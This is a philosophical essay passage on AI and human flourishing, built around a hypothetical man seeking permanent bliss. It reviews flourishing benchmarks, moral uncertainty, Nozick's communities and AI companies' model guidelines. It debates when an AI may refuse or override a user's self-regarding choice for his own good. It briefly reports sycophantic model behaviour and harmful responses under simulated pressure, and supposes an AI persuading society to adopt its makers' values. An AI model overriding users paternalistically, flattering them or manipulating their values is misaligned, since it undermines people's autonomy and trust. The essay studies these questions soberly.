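Nobody has yet run a field trial of return on flourishing. Ruan and colleagues propose trials in businesses and illustrate the method with an imaginary company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Its output rises by 15%, but its workers lose autonomy and financial security, so it has to redesign the project before expanding it.

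In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) put 1,229 questions about flourishing to 28 models and used other models to grade the open-ended answers. The best scored 72 out of 100, and the models did worst on faith, character and meaning. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the scoring method is still relevant.

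The benchmark takes the geometric mean of scores on seven dimensions, so that high scores on some can't easily make up for a low score on another. The penalty for a low score is still mild. A model that scored 90 on six dimensions and 30 on the seventh would get 77, compared with 81 for an ordinary average. It would fail if the benchmark required at least 50 on every dimension.

The choice of dimensions matters too. Six come from Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, who regarded religious community as one route to flourishing but not a basic part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith and spirituality as a seventh, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) openly starts from one tradition. A Buddhist or a secular Epicurean would write a different test, and the same chatbot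 could rank higher or lower on it with the same answers.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models in 48,540 conversations, six for each model on each of 809 measures. Another model played the user, as either a teenager or an adult, and a third model judged the result. The chatbots showed desirable behaviour, such as helping a student to reason instead of handing over the answer, in 68.7% of the tests for it. They avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. Experts checked a sample, and their majority view matched the judging model's verdict in 83.3% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance.

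These figures come from six-turn conversations in which simulated users put pressure on the models, so they don't show that chatbots harm their users in nearly half of ordinary conversations. The researchers also didn't measure what happened to any real person. *Position* (2026), a paper which calls for optimising language models for wellbeing, recommends asking willing users how they are doing days or weeks later, and testing whether repeated conversations increase regret or dependence.

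Asking people later would be clearly better than collecting a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. It would not help with Tomas, because in permanent bliss he would regret nothing. The method works only if people can still judge their earlier choice, and the treatment would remove that ability.

### Whether an AI may refuse Tomas

An AI that refuses Tomas for his own good treats him rather like a child. Laukkonen and colleagues take this objection seriously, and accept that a system designed to promote flourishing can covertly impose its makers' values and push everyone towards the same few ideals. They reply that users should decide what the system aims for. One person might ask an AI to hold her to her long-term plans when she is tempted to drop them, much as a patient relies on a doctor's judgement but can still refuse an operation. Another might prefer an AI that just does what it is told.

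This protects Marta well. But Tomas can pick the obedient system and ask it for bliss, and then positive alignment leads to the same result as preference satisfaction. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI may resist what a user says he wants, so they have not really decided his case.

Ruan replies that satisfying preferences isn't neutral either, because it favours people who already have wealth and accepts whatever desires advertisers, employers and platforms have produced. She would rather have value judgements that people can see and dispute than ones that companies make privately. This is a good answer to a company that claims to have no values, but it doesn't answer Tomas's complaint. Even if his neighbours voted openly for a minimum level of social contact, their rule would stop him from doing what he wants with his own life.

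The floors are much easier to defend when they limit what others may do to a person. A floor on relationships would forbid a company from isolating Marta to sell her a companion. Using the same floor to keep Tomas from choosing solitude seems far more intrusive. The floor on agency bears most directly on his request, because it guarantees people a way out, which permanent bliss lacks.

John Stuart Mill faced a similar question in *On Liberty* (1859). He opposed almost all interference with choices that affect only the chooser, but he denied that anyone should be free to sell himself into slavery, because that would be using his freedom to give it up. Tomas can answer that, unlike a slave, he would have no master to obey. People also make other irreversible choices, such as having a child or refusing treatment that would save their lives. These points are fair, but the better argument against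 permanence is that Tomas might be mistaken and would never be able to find out.

An AI could therefore offer him bliss for two years at a time, as in Nozick's experience machine, with ten ordinary days in between to decide whether to continue. These breaks would take away a little over 1% of his bliss if he always renewed, but they would let him return to his ordinary life if he preferred it. The AI would have to make sure that he renewed because he had enjoyed the bliss and not because he craved more, since people can want something without liking it. It might need to wait for any craving to fade, which may take more than ten days.

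A hedonist may find even this too cautious, because those ten days could be miserable by comparison. But unless she is certain hedonism is true, she has some reason to accept a small loss for the chance to correct a mistake.

An AI devoted to flourishing could also fail Marta. Refusing bliss didn't commit her to spending every evening on self-improvement. If she wanted to give up the cello and watch television, an AI that kept steering her back to practice would also be overruling her, even though philosophers speak more favourably of flourishing than of bliss.

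### Nozick's communities

Giving each person a different AI doesn't settle what kind of society they will share. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book that contains his experience machine thought experiment, Nozick argued that no single society could be best for everyone. He listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Gandhi, and asked whether one kind of life could suit them all.

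He began with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like and fill it with people, but they can all leave and create worlds of their own. If you design a world in which everyone serves you, the others will leave. The worlds that last are those whose members can't imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. In the real-world version, people may form, join and leave communities, and nobody may force one vision on everyone else. A community can have very strict rules, as a monastery does, provided that its members are free to leave.

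Tomas could then join a town of people who live in bliss, and Marta could live in a city that bans it. Advanced AI would make this easier than Nozick could have expected, because a small community could support itself with few or no farmers, doctors and engineers.

Nozick himself recognised some of the difficulties, including that communities affect their neighbours, moving is costly, and children may grow up without hearing of any other way to live. Bliss adds another problem, because the citizens of Tomas's town would be free to leave but would never want to. Freedom to leave usually puts pressure on bad communities because unhappy people go. A town that can make anyone happy would not face that pressure, whatever else was wrong with it.

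As with the experience machine, Marta could lose her friends because they chose bliss, without anyone having wronged her. Someone also has to keep the borders between communities open, protect children and divide up resources. Nozick gave these tasks to a minimal state, and in a post-work society an AI might perform them. Its makers would still have to decide how much land, energy and eventually outer space each community could claim, even though a community that wanted to make hedonium would want all of it.

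### Two theories and three futures

An AI's designers might not be sure which theory of value is correct. A common proposal is to treat this like other kinds of uncertainty. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defended a version of it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). To evaluate an option, the designers would multiply its value under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, and add the results.

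Suppose the designers are choosing between three futures and take seriously both hedonistic utilitarianism and a pluralist theory that values friendship, knowledge and self-direction as well as pleasure. The scores are invented.

| Future | Value if hedonistic utilitarianism is true | Value if pluralism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent bliss for everyone | 100 | 0 |
| Each person chooses | 70 | 80 |
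| Nobody may have permanent bliss | 30 | 60 |

If p is the probability that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, a future that scores H on that theory and L on pluralism has an expected value of

p × H + (1 − p) × L.

If the designers give hedonistic utilitarianism a probability of p = 0.6, bliss for everyone scores 60, free choice scores 74 and the ban scores 42. They should therefore let people choose, even though they think the theory is more likely to be true than not. Bliss for everyone wins only if p is above about 0.73. Free choice does well because it isn't a disaster under either theory.

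The result changes completely if the stakes are much higher under one theory. Hedonistic utilitarians might point out that bliss could eventually fill billions of galaxies, and multiply their whole column by a million. Bliss for everyone then comes out best once p exceeds about three in a million, so the designers would have to impose it on Marta even if they were almost certain that this was wrong. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. It arises with any theory under which the stakes are enormous, including one that treats a minor religious offence as infinitely bad.

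The designers could rescale the columns so that each theory gives its best future 1 and its worst 0. The factor of a million then disappears, and bliss for everyone needs a probability above 70%. But rescaling gives a theory on which very little is at stake as much influence as one on which a great deal is, and adding a dreadful fourth future to the table could change the ranking of the first three. There is also no agreed way to compare a unit of hedonistic value with a unit of pluralist value, so the claim that one theory has a million times more at stake may not make sense.

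Bostrom has suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. The result might resemble his compromise of keeping the Milky Way for people. Bargaining prevents a theory with three seats in a million from deciding the outcome alone, but the designers must still judge how probable each theory is.

### Putting off the permanent choice

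The same table gives a reason to wait. Suppose a long inquiry would reveal which theory is true. With p = 0.6, the designers would have a 60% chance of learning that they should choose the future worth 100 and a 40% chance of learning that they should choose the one worth 80. The expected value of waiting is 92, compared with 74 for the best choice now, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses less than 18 in value. A real inquiry would probably reduce the uncertainty without ending it, and so be worth less than 18.

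MacAskill has argued for this kind of patience. The *Better Futures* essays (2025), some co-written with Fin Moorhouse, claim that a nearly ideal future is a small target and that decisions made around the arrival of advanced AI could last for a very long time, partly because AI could enforce them indefinitely. In 2026 he argued that people should aim for *viatopia*, his term for a condition from which society can steer itself towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would face little risk of catastrophe, keep many options open, give different moral views room to develop and make its major decisions thoughtfully.

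A hedonist can object that every year of waiting is a year without bliss. A century's delay could be a tiny loss for civilisation as a whole, since it is one ten-millionth of a billion years, but Tomas may have thirty years left and would miss the bliss entirely. Society can postpone the permanent decision without making him wait. He could have his renewable two years now, while nobody converts galaxies or rewrites the desires of people who haven't agreed to it.

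Waiting has other risks that are harder to dismiss. Somebody would need enough power to stop an impatient group from claiming the galaxies first, and might keep that power permanently. People would also rely on AI to help them examine their values, and a system that could persuade Marta to choose bliss could also persuade a whole society to adopt its makers' philosophy, with the result passing for reflection. The value of MacAskill's proposal therefore depends on how well it protects disagreement.

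### What the laboratories tell their models

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate requests. It tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage dependence that they would not endorse on reflection, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. When someone asks about a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

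Under that last rule, Claude should lean towards helping Tomas if his treatment were legal. But Anthropic also says it wants to help civilisation avoid bets it can't take back, which seems to favour the renewable version.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, it ranks the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, and in a December 2025 update OpenAI also asked the model to love humanity and be warm. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI tells the model not to be sycophantic and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. In August 2025 the company also said it judged ChatGPT by whether people had done what they came to do, rather than by how long they stayed.

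Both companies' documents therefore reject the goal of maximising pleasure or engagement, but a company can fall short of its stated intentions without meaning to. OpenAI had already told its models not to be sycophantic when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The ImpactBench results also suggest that recent models often behave in ways experts consider harmful when a simulated user pushes them.

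### Who would be entitled to choose

At present the companies write these documents and decide when to change them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that an assistant should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, following principles drawn from fair deliberation across society. Ruan argues that the more consequential a system is, the less right its developer has to define its values alone. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight, so that communities can adapt a common model to their own values. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to uphold core socialist values.

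AI companies have tried involving the public on a small scale. Laukkonen and colleagues report that Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about a thousand people to help draft principles for a model. A model trained on those principles showed less social bias and performed equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec where respondents disagreed with it. It rejected some of their proposals, including ones on erotica and tailored political content, because it thought them too risky.

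These exercises consulted the public but left the final decision with the companies. That may be acceptable for a chatbot's manners, since a user who dislikes them can switch to a competitor. It is much harder to accept for a system that divides up resources or raises children, because the people it affects could not switch to another one.

Who should decide depends largely on who has to live with the result. Tomas has the best claim to decide about his own brain, though his society may insist that the change be reversible. Marta has the same claim over hers, and no estimate of what a wiser Marta would choose should override it. But if Tomas had a six-year-old daughter, that claim would not entitle him to give her permanent bliss. An AI would have good reason to refuse until she was old enough to decide for herself, and to make sure in the meantime she met people who had chosen differently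 from her father.
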